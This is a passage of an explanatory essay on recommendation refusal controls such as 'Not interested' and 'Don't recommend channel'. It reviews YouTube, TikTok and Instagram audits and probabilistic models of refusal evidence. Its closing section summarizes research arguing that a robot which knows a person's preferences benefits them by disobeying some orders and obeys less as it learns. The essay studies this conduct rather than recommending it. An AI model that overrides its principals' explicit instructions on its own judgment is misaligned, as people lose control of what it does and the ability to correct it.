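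In the "stain" phase, each account watched 40 videos on its topic for up to 30 minutes each. In the "scrub" phase, it used one method 40 times to try to get rid of the topic. Accounts assigned to "Not interested" reloaded the homepage each time and pressed the button on a video from a channel on the topic, if there was one. Accounts assigned to "Don't recommend channel" did the same with that button. Other accounts deleted videos from their history, disliked videos or watched politically neutral news, and a control group only reloaded the page. Five accounts per topic used each method. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations after each phase and labeled the channels by hand.

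The stain phase worked on the homepage. For example, the alt-right's share of recommendations rose from 2% to 20%, and antitheism's rose from 11% to 37%. The table shows each topic's share of the homepage before and after the scrub phase.

| Method | Alt-right | Antitheism | Political left | Political right | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only reload the page | 20% → 22% | 32% → 38% | 20% → 34% | 32% → 42% | +32% |
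| "Not interested" | 18% → 0% | 42% → 2% | 28% → 10% | 26% → 2% | −88% |
| Delete from history | 20% → 0% | 32% → 24% | 30% → 0% | 24% → 4% | −77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 28% → 10% | 44% → 22% | 30% → 16% | 36% → 24% | −49% |
| Dislike watched videos | 20% → 4% | 30% → 10% | 24% → 28% | 32% → 16% | −45% |
| Watch neutral news | 12% → 8% | 34% → 22% | 32% → 18% | 26% → 16% | −38% |
| Open and dislike recommended videos | 20% → 8% | 42% → 14% | 32% → 24% | 26% → 34% | −30% |

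Only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" produced statistically significant reductions for all four topics. Each percentage is based on about 50 recommendations, so a single video changes it by about two points, and small differences between methods mean little. The advantage of "Not interested" over "Don't recommend channel" is more convincing because "Not interested" left less of the topic on the homepage in all four cases.

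The "Don't recommend channel" button almost entirely removed the refused channels from recommendations, but other channels on the same topic remained. "Not interested" removed the refused channels and most other channels on the topic. Its effect was therefore much broader than the single video YouTube says it covers, at least for accounts that pressed it repeatedly.

Deleting videos from the history came second, although it doesn't express a refusal. These accounts had watched 40 videos and then made 40 deletions, which erased nearly all the evidence of their interest. Removing videos from the history also worked better than "Dislike" or "Not interested" in Mozilla's experiment. Deletion lets users remove engagement signals themselves, while an option discussed for X would have the platform ignore engagement it distrusts instead of increasing the penalty for refusals.

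Opening a recommended video to dislike it worked worst, and for the political right, the topic's share even rose. YouTube may have counted opening the video as interest, which would have partly canceled the dislike, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

No method had a significant effect on the recommendations YouTube shows in a sidebar next to the video that is playing. In the "Not interested" accounts, the topic's share of the sidebar fell by 9% on average, but for antitheism it rose from 40% to 48%. The researchers always collected these recommendations next to the same on-topic video. An earlier audit by Tomlein and colleagues did reduce conspiracy videos in the sidebar, but it took the first measurement next to a video promoting the theory and the second next to one debunking it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the sidebar may depend more on the current video than on the user's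 earlier actions. The betting viewer could clear betting from YouTube's homepage by pressing "Not interested", then open one betting video from a search and find more next to it.

### Why do the YouTube audits disagree?

The two studies disagree mainly about "Not interested", which came last in Mozilla's experiment with 11% and first in Liu and colleagues' with 88%. "Don't recommend channel" had similar results in both, 43% and 49%, although the measures are too different for the match to mean much. Neither study tested why the results for "Not interested" differ, so the explanations below are conjecture.

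The most plausible explanation for the different results is the number of presses. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each, on whatever subjects annoyed them, while the scripted accounts made up to 40 attempts in a few hours, all on one topic. A single press is ambiguous, since the person may dislike the presenter or have already seen the video, but dozens of presses on one topic are much less ambiguous. If YouTube's system infers the scope of "Not interested" from a pattern of presses, it would need several before it recommended less of that topic. A press on "Don't recommend channel" identifies a specific channel, so the system could act on it immediately. This would explain why "Not interested" worked so much better in the second study while the results for "Don't recommend channel" hardly changed.

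What people did after refusing could also matter. Liu and colleagues point out that Mozilla's volunteers may have watched similar videos afterward, giving YouTube a reason to recommend the topic again, whereas the scripted accounts that pressed "Not interested" did not. Random assignment should have spread this watching evenly across Mozilla's groups, so it probably didn't favor one button, but it could have made all of them less effective. The volunteers could also use YouTube's own buttons alongside Mozilla's. If people in the control group noticed that "Stop Recommending" did nothing and used YouTube's menu instead, their recommendations would have improved, and every button would have looked less effective than it was.

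Mozilla measured similarity to one rejected video, while Liu and colleagues measured whether the channel belonged to a topic. The most obviously similar video is often the next one from the same channel, which might have given "Don't recommend channel" an advantage in Mozilla's experiment. But that button still did best when Mozilla repeated the comparison using only pairs of videos from different channels, so this can't be the whole explanation.

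Finally, the 88% is for the homepage alone, while Mozilla's percentages combine the homepage and the sidebar. Mozilla also found the buttons less effective in the sidebar. It suggests this is because YouTube can better predict what will hold someone's attention while they are watching a particular video, and so gives their feedback less weight. Including the sidebar would have lowered the results for every button, which helps explain Mozilla's low numbers but not why "Not interested" came last.

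The two studies are compatible if occasional use of "Not interested" has little effect beyond the refused video but sustained use can clear a topic from the homepage. A direct test would have volunteers press the same button different numbers of times on one topic.

### Accounts that watched and then refused

Kaplan and colleagues tested what happens on TikTok when someone watches each recommended video in full and then presses "Not interested" on it. They used automated accounts running on simulated Android phones. According to Northeastern Global News (2026), they wanted to check users' complaints that "Not Interested" didn't retain their preferences. Neither YouTube audit tested this combination, though Liu and colleagues had some accounts watch videos and later dislike them.

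Two TikTok accounts with different viewing histories will get different feeds regardless of which controls are used, so the researchers needed accounts with identical histories. They "cloned" accounts by recording the data that one account sent to TikTok as it watched videos, altering the data so that it seemed to come from a new account, and sending it again. TikTok then had the same viewing history for the new account, which had never played a video. To check the method, they made four clones of an account that watched cooking videos and requested the next 200 videos for each account, without reporting any of them as watched. The clones' share of cooking videos was statistically indistinguishable from the original's and far above that of three accounts with no history.

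The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. Each account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic in full and swiping past the rest within two seconds. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo classified videos as on or off topic using their descriptions, hashtags and creators' profiles. Its labels matched those of human raters about 94% to 96% of the time, but it missed about a fifth of cooking videos, so the cooking figures are probably somewhat low.

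TikTok adapted quickly. The account that watched betting videos got 89 of them among its 200 videos, compared with three for an account that swiped past everything. The researchers then cloned the accounts that had shown an interest and had the clones behave in different ways.

In a first test, two cloned accounts kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two watched them and then pressed "Not Interested". Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that of accounts with no cooking history.

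This is the most direct evidence on conflicts like the betting viewer's. The accounts with 30.5% and those with 4.75% both watched the cooking videos, so the difference comes from the button. TikTok evidently gave the refusal much more weight than the view just before it. Watching and refusing reduced cooking videos more than skipping them did, although skipping gives the system almost no watch time to learn from. So TikTok's ranking doesn't simply follow watch time, and someone who refuses consistently can get far less of a topic while still watching what appears.

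Kaplan and colleagues then compared skipping and refusing in five runs for each topic. Refusing left significantly fewer videos on the topic than skipping did in ten of the 15 runs, including four of the five for betting. In the other five runs, skipping did about as well. None of the 15 runs included accounts that kept watching without refusing, so only the cooking test provides a comparison with uninterrupted watching.

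### When the accounts stopped refusing

In the last phase, some accounts changed their behavior for another 200 videos while the others carried on as before. One skipping account in each run went back to watching the topic, and one refusing account kept watching but stopped pressing the button. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if an account that had changed its behavior got significantly more videos on the topic than the matching account that hadn't.

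| Topic | Share of feed after watching the topic | Share with no such history | Refusing beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All topics | – | – | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

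The effect of pressing "Not Interested" lasted better than the effect of skipping. In ten of the 15 runs, an account that stopped pressing the button and simply watched didn't get significantly more of the topic than one that kept pressing it.

However, the test could miss a fairly large return of refused videos. If the account that kept refusing saw five betting videos in 200, the other account would have had to see about 17 to count as relapsed. Betting videos are also rare in an ordinary TikTok feed, so accounts that had got rid of them had few chances to show renewed interest by watching them again. That may be why betting relapsed least often. If so, the low rate is weak evidence of how TikTok treats refusals of betting in particular.

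A relapse doesn't show whether TikTok ignored a refusal or correctly responded to a change of mind. Someone who refuses cooking videos during a diet and enjoys them again afterwards would want TikTok to respond as it did in these runs. But if someone refuses betting videos because they find betting hard to resist, and then gives in and watches them, they would want the refusal to hold. TikTok would have the same record of both people, a refusal followed by watching. Scripted accounts have no preferences, so these runs can't show which response was right.

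Relapse in the skipping accounts is better evidence of a change of mind than relapse in the refusing accounts. The skipping accounts began to watch videos they had previously avoided, which in a real person would suggest renewed interest. The refusing accounts had watched the videos all along, and their only change was to stop pressing the button. A person might stop because they no longer minded the videos or because they were tired of pressing it.

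Whether TikTok failed to follow a refusal in those five runs depends on what the refusal covered. If a long series of presses amounts to refusing the topic, TikTok let watching override a refusal that nobody had withdrawn. If each press covered only one video, TikTok could show other videos on the same subject without violating any refusal.

### How far do scripted accounts resemble people?

Scripted accounts can isolate the effect of one button by leaving out most of what people do. Kaplan and colleagues list likes, comments, shares, reports and follows among the missing behavior. Their accounts also refused with perfect consistency, whereas a person might press the button on only every fourth betting video. The 4.75% may therefore be close to the best result a TikTok user could get.

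Some of these differences could make refusals look weaker than they are. The accounts gave up one topic without taking up another, whereas a person who refuses betting videos usually watches something else. TikTok can then replace the betting videos with ones it has reason to think the person wants.

The researchers also warn that a statistically significant change can still be too small to satisfy the user. Suppose the number of betting videos in the betting viewer's feed fell from 89 in 200 to 20 in 200. An audit would correctly report a large effect, but one video in ten would still be about betting, and the viewer might well complain that the button doesn't work.

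The scripted tests were short. Liu and colleagues' accounts finished both phases in less than six hours on average, and each of Kaplan and colleagues' phases lasted 200 videos. Mozilla's experiment is better evidence of how long the effects of a refusal last. Mozilla compared recommendations made within a week of a refusal, within four weeks and later, and found no significant change in the buttons' effectiveness.

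Platforms also change their systems. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that audits of the app are hard to reproduce and that their findings stay valid only briefly. Both YouTube studies used data from 2022, so their percentages are a poor guide to how YouTube's buttons perform in late 2026. The broader findings, such as the difference between the homepage and the sidebar, may have stayed more accurate because two separate methods produced them.

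### Can people find the button?

A refusal control doesn't help someone who has never heard of it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube, excluded those who failed attention checks and adjusted the results to match the age and gender of American users. The table shows what share knew of each control and, among those who knew of it and had received unwanted recommendations, what share had used it. People who had used a control rated its effectiveness from 1 to 5.

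| Control | Knew of it | Had used it | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dislike" | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete from history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

Users thought the best-known control worked worst. The low use of "Dislike" to refuse recommendations suggests that most people don't see it as a way to do that. About 44% didn't know that "Not interested" existed.

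Users rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", which fits Mozilla's results but contradicts Liu and colleagues' own audit. This is possibly because anyone can check whether a channel has disappeared, while a partial reduction in a topic is hard to notice. Mozilla draws a similar distinction between buttons that people may read as clear instructions, such as "Don't recommend channel", and as expressions of taste, such as "Dislike".

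The controls are also awkward to reach. On TikTok, users find "Not Interested" in the Share menu or by pressing and holding a video, a placement Kaplan and colleagues describe as unintuitive. On YouTube's homepage, it is in a menu beside the title. On a television, viewers have to press and hold a button on the remote, according to YouTube's help page.

Mozilla tested whether an easier button would change how often people refuse recommendations. Participants who could see "Stop Recommending" gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, counting both Mozilla's button and YouTube's own controls, compared with 37 for those who couldn't. This difference wasn't statistically significant because a few very active people made the averages too variable. Among participants who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23, and that difference was significant. People who saw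 the button didn't watch significantly fewer videos. Menu design is therefore part of the reason refusals are scarce, and that scarcity makes them hard for ranking models to learn from.

Mozilla also recommends labels that describe what a control will do, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic", instead of the opinion a user expresses by pressing it. Users would then know what their refusal covers before they press the control, and the platform would be committing to a result that an auditor could check.

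If a refusal is to last until users withdraw it, they also need to be able to find out how to withdraw it. YouTube lets users clear their past "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" feedback, but only through their Google account's activity page, which is separate from the feed where they gave it.

### Blocks, mutes and Instagram

There is little evidence on how well blocks and mutes work. The audits of YouTube and TikTok didn't test them, and "Don't recommend channel" is only a rough equivalent of a block, because it affects recommendations but not whether someone can contact the user. X's published code includes a filter that removes blocked and muted accounts before scoring, but the code alone can't show how well the filter works.

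The closest tests are of Instagram's safety features for teenagers. For Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), researchers tested 47 features in March, June and July 2025, using accounts they set up for invented teenagers, parents and strangers. They found that using "not interested" did not significantly change the type of content Instagram recommended. They checked whether each feature worked as Meta, Instagram's owner, described it, and did not measure how often teenagers see harmful content, so the finding can't be compared with Mozilla's 11% or Kaplan and colleagues' 4.75%.

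One of the features, Multi-block, is supposed to extend a block to other accounts the blocked person creates, but it left linked accounts on the same device unblocked. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to escape a stalker, but it doesn't show that the original block failed. Fairplay recommends that Meta regularly test blocking and restricting across the whole product.

Hidden Words, a filter for offensive comments and message requests, also performed badly. The researchers used one teenager's account to send another a message that contained a sexist insult and told the recipient to kill herself. Instagram neither hid the message nor warned anyone. Like a mute on the word "parlay", both features let through whatever they didn't recognize.

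A Meta spokesperson rejected the report, saying it misstated how the company's safety tools work and how parents and teenagers use them (Irish Examiner, *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk*).

The Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* tested 86 child-safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and found that 51 failed. A feature passed only if it worked as described and a child could realistically use it. Features that worked but were buried in the settings therefore counted as failures, so the total doesn't show how many refusal controls have no effect.

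Instagram has since let users remove topics that Meta's AI thinks they like and list what they want to see less of, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. Fairplay's researchers finished testing before these controls arrived, so their result for "not interested" doesn't show whether Instagram complies when a user refuses a whole topic.

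## How much evidence does a refusal carry?

The audits show how strongly YouTube and TikTok respond to a refusal, but not how strongly they should. That depends partly on how much pressing "Not interested" shows about what the person wants. A few views can outweigh that evidence or barely count against it, depending on why people watch.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

Robots can learn what people want from many kinds of behavior, such as spoken instructions, a shove or a press of the off switch. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes interpreting each of these as a choice from a set of things the person could have done, and assumes that people tend to choose what leads to the better outcome.

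Someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing and let it carry on with its plan. Switching it off therefore suggests that the person prefers the robot stopping where it is to the plan, and the robot should avoid similar plans in future. The options a person is choosing between are often implicit, and an engineer who gets them wrong can draw the wrong conclusion.

People don't always choose the better option, so the method gives each option c a probability:

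P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)).

Here r(c) is how much the person values the outcome of option c, and the sum covers every option in the set. The number β measures how reliably the person picks better outcomes. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that chatbot developers use.

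A viewer can press "Not interested" and get less betting, or keep the same feed. Suppose one viewer values a feed with less betting 1 point more than the current one, another values it 1 point less, and β = 1. If pressing took no effort, the first would press 73% of the time and the second 27%, so a press would be 2.7 times as likely from the viewer who wants less betting.

Opening a menu does take effort, and Jeon and colleagues say their method can include it. If we subtract 4 points for the effort, the probabilities of a press fall to 4.7% and 0.7%, and a press is now about seven times as likely from the viewer who wants less betting. Not pressing is almost uninformative, because both viewers leave the button alone at least 95% of the time. A refusal can therefore be strong evidence even when refusals are rare.

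How much a refusal tells us also depends on what else the user could have chosen. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot near lava that a person could either push onto a new path or switch off. In one layout, every possible push sent the robot through the lava, so switching it off was the best choice. A robot that took account of the rejected pushes became more confident that lava was bad. Similarly, someone who presses "Not interested" when "Don't recommend channel" is in the same menu has passed up a way to refuse the channel, which suggests that the channel isn't the main problem.

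This inference holds only if people know both controls and choose between them deliberately. Most of the YouTube users in Liu and colleagues' survey didn't know about "Don't recommend channel". In the robot simulations, when the person chose a type of feedback at random, treating that choice as deliberate led to large errors about what the person wanted.

### Four views and one refusal

Bayes' rule combines several signals into one estimate. It starts with the odds that the viewer wants more betting videos and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each signal. This ratio is the probability of the signal if the viewer wants more, divided by its probability if they don't. The numbers below are invented.

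Suppose the odds start even, at 1 to 1, and the viewer watches four betting videos to the end. People who want more betting finish 90% of these videos and people who don't finish 30%, so each complete view has a ratio of 3. Four views raise the odds to

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1.

The viewer then presses "Not interested" once. If this is 50 times as likely from someone who doesn't want more betting, the odds fall to

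81 / 50 = 1.62 to 1.

The system now estimates a 62% chance that the viewer wants more betting videos, so it keeps showing them, even though it treated the refusal as far stronger evidence than any single view.

Suppose the videos are hard to stop watching, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and people who don't want more still finish 85% of them. Each view then has a ratio of 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, and four views raise the odds that the viewer wants more to only 1.26 to 1. After the same refusal, the odds are about 40 to 1 against.

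| Share of videos finished by people who don't want more | Ratio for each view | Odds after four views | Chance of wanting more after four views and one refusal | Views needed to outweigh one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 81 to 1 | 62% | 4 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 5.1 to 1 | 9% | 10 |
| 85% | 1.06 | 1.26 to 1 | 2.5% | 69 |

Giving the refusal more weight has a smaller effect. If a refusal were 100 times as likely from someone who doesn't want more as from someone who does, the 62% in the top row would fall to 45%, and one more complete view would raise it to 71%. Because views are so much more common than refusals, small errors in how much evidence each view carries add up. An engineer who wants to predict preferences accurately should usually find out why people watch before adjusting the weight on refusals.

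### Twenty views are not twenty separate facts

Jeon and colleagues point out that multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent once the person's preferences are fixed. Views of similar videos often aren't independent, because someone who finds one betting video hard to resist will probably find the next one hard too.

Suppose half of the people who don't want more betting find it hard to resist and finish 85% of the videos, while the other half finish 30%. The average is 57.5%, so an engineer might give every view a ratio of 0.9/0.575, or about 1.57. After twenty views, the odds that the viewer wants more would be about 7,800 to 1.

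This is a large overestimate. Anyone who has finished the first ten videos almost certainly either wants betting or can't resist it, and another view does little to show which. Calculating the probability of all twenty views for each group gives odds of only about 6 to 1. After a single refusal with a ratio of 1 to 50, the engineer would calculate odds of 156 to 1 in favor of more betting, when the correct odds are 8 to 1 against.

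The betting viewer's twenty refusals have the same weakness. A viewer who misread the button the first time probably misread it the other nineteen times, so twenty presses may be little better than one as evidence that the viewer understood it.

### Slips and single bad videos

Accidental presses are different, because one accident doesn't make another much more likely. They can still considerably weaken the evidence from a single refusal. Suppose people who want less betting content deliberately press the button on 1% of betting videos, people who want more never do so deliberately, and everyone presses it by accident on 0.02%. A press is then 51 times as likely from someone who wants less. If the accident rate rises to 0.1%, a press is only 11 times as likely from someone who wants less, but presses on two different betting videos are 121 times as likely.

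Controls that take several taps probably prevent most accidental refusals. An easier button, like the one Mozilla tested, may produce more accidental presses along with the additional deliberate ones. Letting users briefly undo a press would help the platform tell the accidental presses from the deliberate ones.

A deliberate refusal can also be about something narrower than the topic. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with likes. Someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may like the awards, the artist or her dress.

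One press therefore has a different ratio for each possible scope. It might be 1 to 50 for wanting that video, 1 to 4 for wanting betting videos in general and close to 1 to 1 for wanting sport. With a ratio of 1 to 4, four views worth 3 each would leave the odds at about 20 to 1 that the user wants more betting videos. That could well be right, since one bad video is weak evidence that a regular viewer has lost interest in the whole subject.

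Facebook's *Building a Better News Feed for You* (2016) treats hiding someone's story as a sign of less interest in hearing from that person. But Facebook's *More Ways to Control What You See in Your News Feed* (2014) had already introduced an option to ask to see less after hiding a story. If people noticed this option and didn't use it, their hide was weaker evidence that they objected to more than that story than it would have been before the option existed.

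### People who hid almost everything

For a few Facebook users, hiding a post hardly counted as a refusal. Tas and Wang (2015) explain in *A Better Understanding of "Hide"* that most people hid posts only occasionally, and that hiding was usually a strong sign that someone didn't want to see a post. But a small group hid a very large number, and some of them hid almost every post in their feed, including ones they had liked or commented on.

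Business Insider's *Facebook had to change its newsfeed* quotes Will Oremus of Slate, who explains that about 5% of users did 85% of the hiding, and a small subset of them hid nearly every post they saw. These "superhiders" hid posts to mark them as read, much as people archive emails in Gmail, but Facebook's ranking system had been treating the hides as dislike.

Hiding a post can be much stronger evidence from one person than from another. Suppose a superhider hides 95% of the posts they don't want more of and 90% of the posts they do. They are only about 1.06 times as likely to hide an unwanted post as a wanted one, so a hide from them is almost no evidence, like a view of a video that people can't resist. For someone who hides 1% of unwanted posts and 0.02% of wanted ones, the ratio is 50, which makes a hide excellent evidence.

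Facebook reduced the effect of hiding a post for people who hid a lot of posts, and didn't change it for everyone else. Tas and Wang write that the heavy hiders then saw more stories from their friends and the Pages they followed, and more of what interested them, but give no measurements. Tas and Wang expected the total number of hidden posts to rise as a result, but in this case a rise would not be a sign that the feed had got worse.

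If 5% of users do 85% of the hiding, they hide about 108 times as many posts per person as the other 95%. A model trained on everyone's hides would learn mainly from that small group. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, warn of this selection bias and add that people can game user controls. They also report that the controls, when people use them, correlate well with measures of quality and with survey answers.

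Like superhiders, the betting viewer engages with videos and then refuses them. But superhiders hid posts on every subject, while the betting viewer refuses betting videos but not cooking videos. This selectivity is good evidence that the refusals are about betting. A platform should therefore compare a person's refusals with how they treat the rest of their feed, and shouldn't discount a refusal merely because the person watched the video first.

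### People who press to steer the feed

Some people use feedback to improve their future feed, even when the feedback misrepresents what they think of the current item. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analyzed the behavior of 657, who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions.

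The researchers changed only what they told participants. Before the second session, they told some that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest nothing about it. Participants in the likes group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the listening-time group. Because all the songs came from the same random pool, differences in taste or recommendation quality can't explain the gap.

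Cen and colleagues also told half the participants at the start that they would get personalized recommendations at the end. These participants gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have moved through the songs quickly to give the algorithm more information.

The instructions about likes could have prompted some people to do what they thought the researchers wanted. That explanation fits the recommendation result less well, since participants also clicked more often on controls the researchers never mentioned, such as pause and rewind. But the counts combine likes with dislikes, so they don't show how much refusals alone increased.

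Survey answers from the same participants show how strategy can affect refusals. One wrote that on YouTube they "like things I don't and dislike things I do" to avoid being pigeonholed. Another gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted more punk. ChatGPT classified about 47% of participants as clearly strategizing on the platforms they normally use, but its results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points over ten attempts.

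Suppose the betting viewer enjoys every betting video but presses "Not interested" because the feed contains nothing else. An engineer who treats the press as a rating of the video will wrongly conclude that the viewer disliked it. One who treats it as a choice between two future feeds, as in Jeon and colleagues' method, will correctly conclude that the viewer wants less betting.

People who know that a system tracks their viewing time can also change it strategically, so neither a long view nor a short one is a pure measure of taste. The participant who gave dislikes to things they enjoyed also left things playing and walked out of the room. Li and colleagues illustrate the same kind of steering with a design student who quickly skips videos she normally enjoys because her feed has become repetitive.

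As a result, a platform can't measure the strength of a refusal once and rely on that number forever. If it announces that "Not interested" will now have a stronger effect, people may start using the button for different reasons or on different videos. Cen and colleagues similarly argue that when a platform tests a new algorithm, a rise in likes might mean that people enjoy the new recommendations or that they are working harder to correct them. Their participants had explicit information about a music player, but people on TikTok or YouTube have to guess how the algorithm works, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

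### How old is the refusal?

An accurate refusal becomes weaker evidence as people's preferences change. Suppose someone refused betting content a year ago, and the refusal put the odds at 50 to 1 against their wanting more. If there is now a 30% chance that their taste has changed enough to make the odds even again, the chance that they want betting content rises from about 2% to 16%, and the old refusal puts the odds at only about 5 to 1 against. Old views also become weaker evidence in this way, so a system that discounts refusals faster than views will favor engagement without a statistical reason.

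If a user starts watching more of something they refused, the recommender may have caused the change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that it is hard to tell whether a system has learned what users like, users have changed on their own, or the system has changed them. If a platform keeps showing betting videos after a refusal and the viewer gradually watches more of them, the increase may be partly a result of the platform ignoring the refusal.

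Ashton and Franklin distinguish preferences from meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and wish they liked it. Meta-preferences can change, for example after a serious illness, but Ashton and Franklin argue they are more stable than ordinary preferences. A refusal from someone tired of one tipster might therefore be out of date within weeks, while one from someone who wishes betting didn't appeal to them could remain accurate for years.

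The button records both refusals in the same way. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could show users the preferences it has inferred and let them confirm or reject each one. If a user rejects an inferred taste for 1970s musicals, the system can treat the recent viewing of them as an anomaly. The same check would help a platform decide whether new views of betting videos mean that an old refusal no longer applies.

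### Can more data settle it?

The likelihood ratios for views and refusals depend on how often people act against their own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a platform can't learn this from a record of behavior, however long. Franklin and colleagues cite this result in their discussion of preference change.

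Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and for any set of wants, some planner would produce exactly those actions. Someone who watches betting content every night might want to watch it and pursue it sensibly, or might hate it and reliably do the opposite of what they want.

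Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behavior doesn't reveal what they want. A programmer can take a description of someone who wants to bet and acts sensibly, then reverse both the wants and the planner by adding two minus signs. The new description is almost as short and predicts the same behavior. Other very short descriptions are just as unhelpful, such as one in which the person wants nothing and acts as they do. A realistic account is likely to be longer, because it has to specify which biases the person has and how strong each one is. Years of additional viewing data would make no difference, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict everything the person will do.

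The reward-rational formula avoids this problem by assuming that people usually choose what they prefer and that their mistakes are random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many choices, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that systematic ones don't, and that a person who keeps making the same mistake can mislead a system built on this assumption. Four impulsive views in a row are a small example of such a repeated mistake.

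Refusals are also behavior, so adding them to the record still leaves the need for an assumption. In principle, a person could press "Not interested" only on what they want more of. Hardly anyone would find this plausible, but ruling it out requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about what people are likely to want or how they make mistakes that observation alone can't supply. People rely on such beliefs whenever they judge that a friend is acting against the friend's own interests. Because people often agree in these judgments, Armstrong and Mindermann think they must share some of these assumptions.

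Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, show how a platform can build a ranking system on an assumption of this kind. They used data from millions of Twitter users and assumed that people almost never valued a tweet on which they clicked "See less often". They called this signal the anchor because it gives "value" its meaning in their model. They then used the anchor, other data and some further assumptions to estimate how strongly each behavior indicates value. A retweet was stronger evidence than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click.

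They also assumed that once a user clicks "See less often", the user's earlier behavior gives no further evidence of whether they valued the tweet. Under a similar assumption for TikTok, watching a betting video to the end wouldn't count in its favor once the viewer pressed "Not interested". But the assumption would apply only to that video, and the system would still have to infer how the viewer felt about the next one.

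Engineers can use refusals as an anchor to estimate the likelihood ratio for watching, instead of guessing 3 or 1.06. If refused videos are unwanted, and people watch other unwanted videos the same way, the share of refused betting videos that people finish is an estimate of how often they finish videos they don't want. Among the Kuaishou users who flagged videos, watch time did not predict which ones they rejected, so these assumptions give it a likelihood ratio close to 1. That probably understates the value of watch time, because the recorded time includes the time users spent finding the menu.

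The anchor would fail badly for superhiders. They hid many posts they had liked, so a model trained to take every hide as accurate would treat a like as weak evidence that someone values a post. Surveys could reveal such errors. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can survey a random sample of users, which avoids the selection bias in buttons that some people press constantly and others never touch. The platform could ask people whether they want more posts like a given one, then compare their answers with their button presses to estimate how often each kind of user refuses something they want. It would then be relying on survey answers instead of the button, and Bernheim's doubts about what people mean by such answers would apply.

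## Is a refusal evidence to weigh or an instruction to follow?

Suppose TikTok could predict almost perfectly that the betting viewer, who has pressed "Not interested" on twenty betting videos, would enjoy the next one and not regret watching it. On the evidence view, a refusal matters only as evidence of the viewer's preferences, so TikTok may show the video once it has learned those preferences in some other way. On the instruction view, TikTok may not show the video, however good its prediction, because the viewer has told it not to.

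### When disobeying helps

AI researchers have worked out the evidence view in detail, using models of a robot that takes orders from a person. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the robot tries to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows what that is. In each round, the person orders an action and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The robot learns about the person's preferences from the orders so far.

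If people always ordered what was best for them, the robot should always obey. Milli and colleagues prove that this is the only case in which the best possible robot would do so. Their model of a fallible person makes the probability of ordering an action proportional to

exp(value of the action / β).

Here a higher β means more mistakes, the reverse of its meaning in Jeon and colleagues' formula. If one of two actions is 2 points better than the other, a person with β = 1 gives the wrong order 12% of the time. A robot that already knew the person's preferences could ignore those wrong orders and gain an average of 0.12 × 2 = 0.24 points per order over a robot that always obeyed. At β = 2, the person is wrong 27% of the time and the gain is 0.54 points. Less reliable people therefore gain more from a robot that can disobey, although the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

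A user can refuse something by accident. TikTok puts "Not interested" in the Share menu, so someone who has happily watched cooking videos for years could press it while trying to send a recipe to a friend. Ignoring that press would give them the feed they want.

As the robot in the model learns more, it obeys less. In the simulations, it eventually followed only the orders that were best for the person, and by then it would have taken the same actions whatever the person said. For a feed, this means that refusals matter less as the system gets better at predicting what people want.

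### When the robot's model is wrong

These results depend on the robot having the right model of the person. The robot calculates an action's value as a weighted sum of its features. Milli and colleagues found that if those features leave out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often, and the person can end up worse off than with a robot that always obeys.

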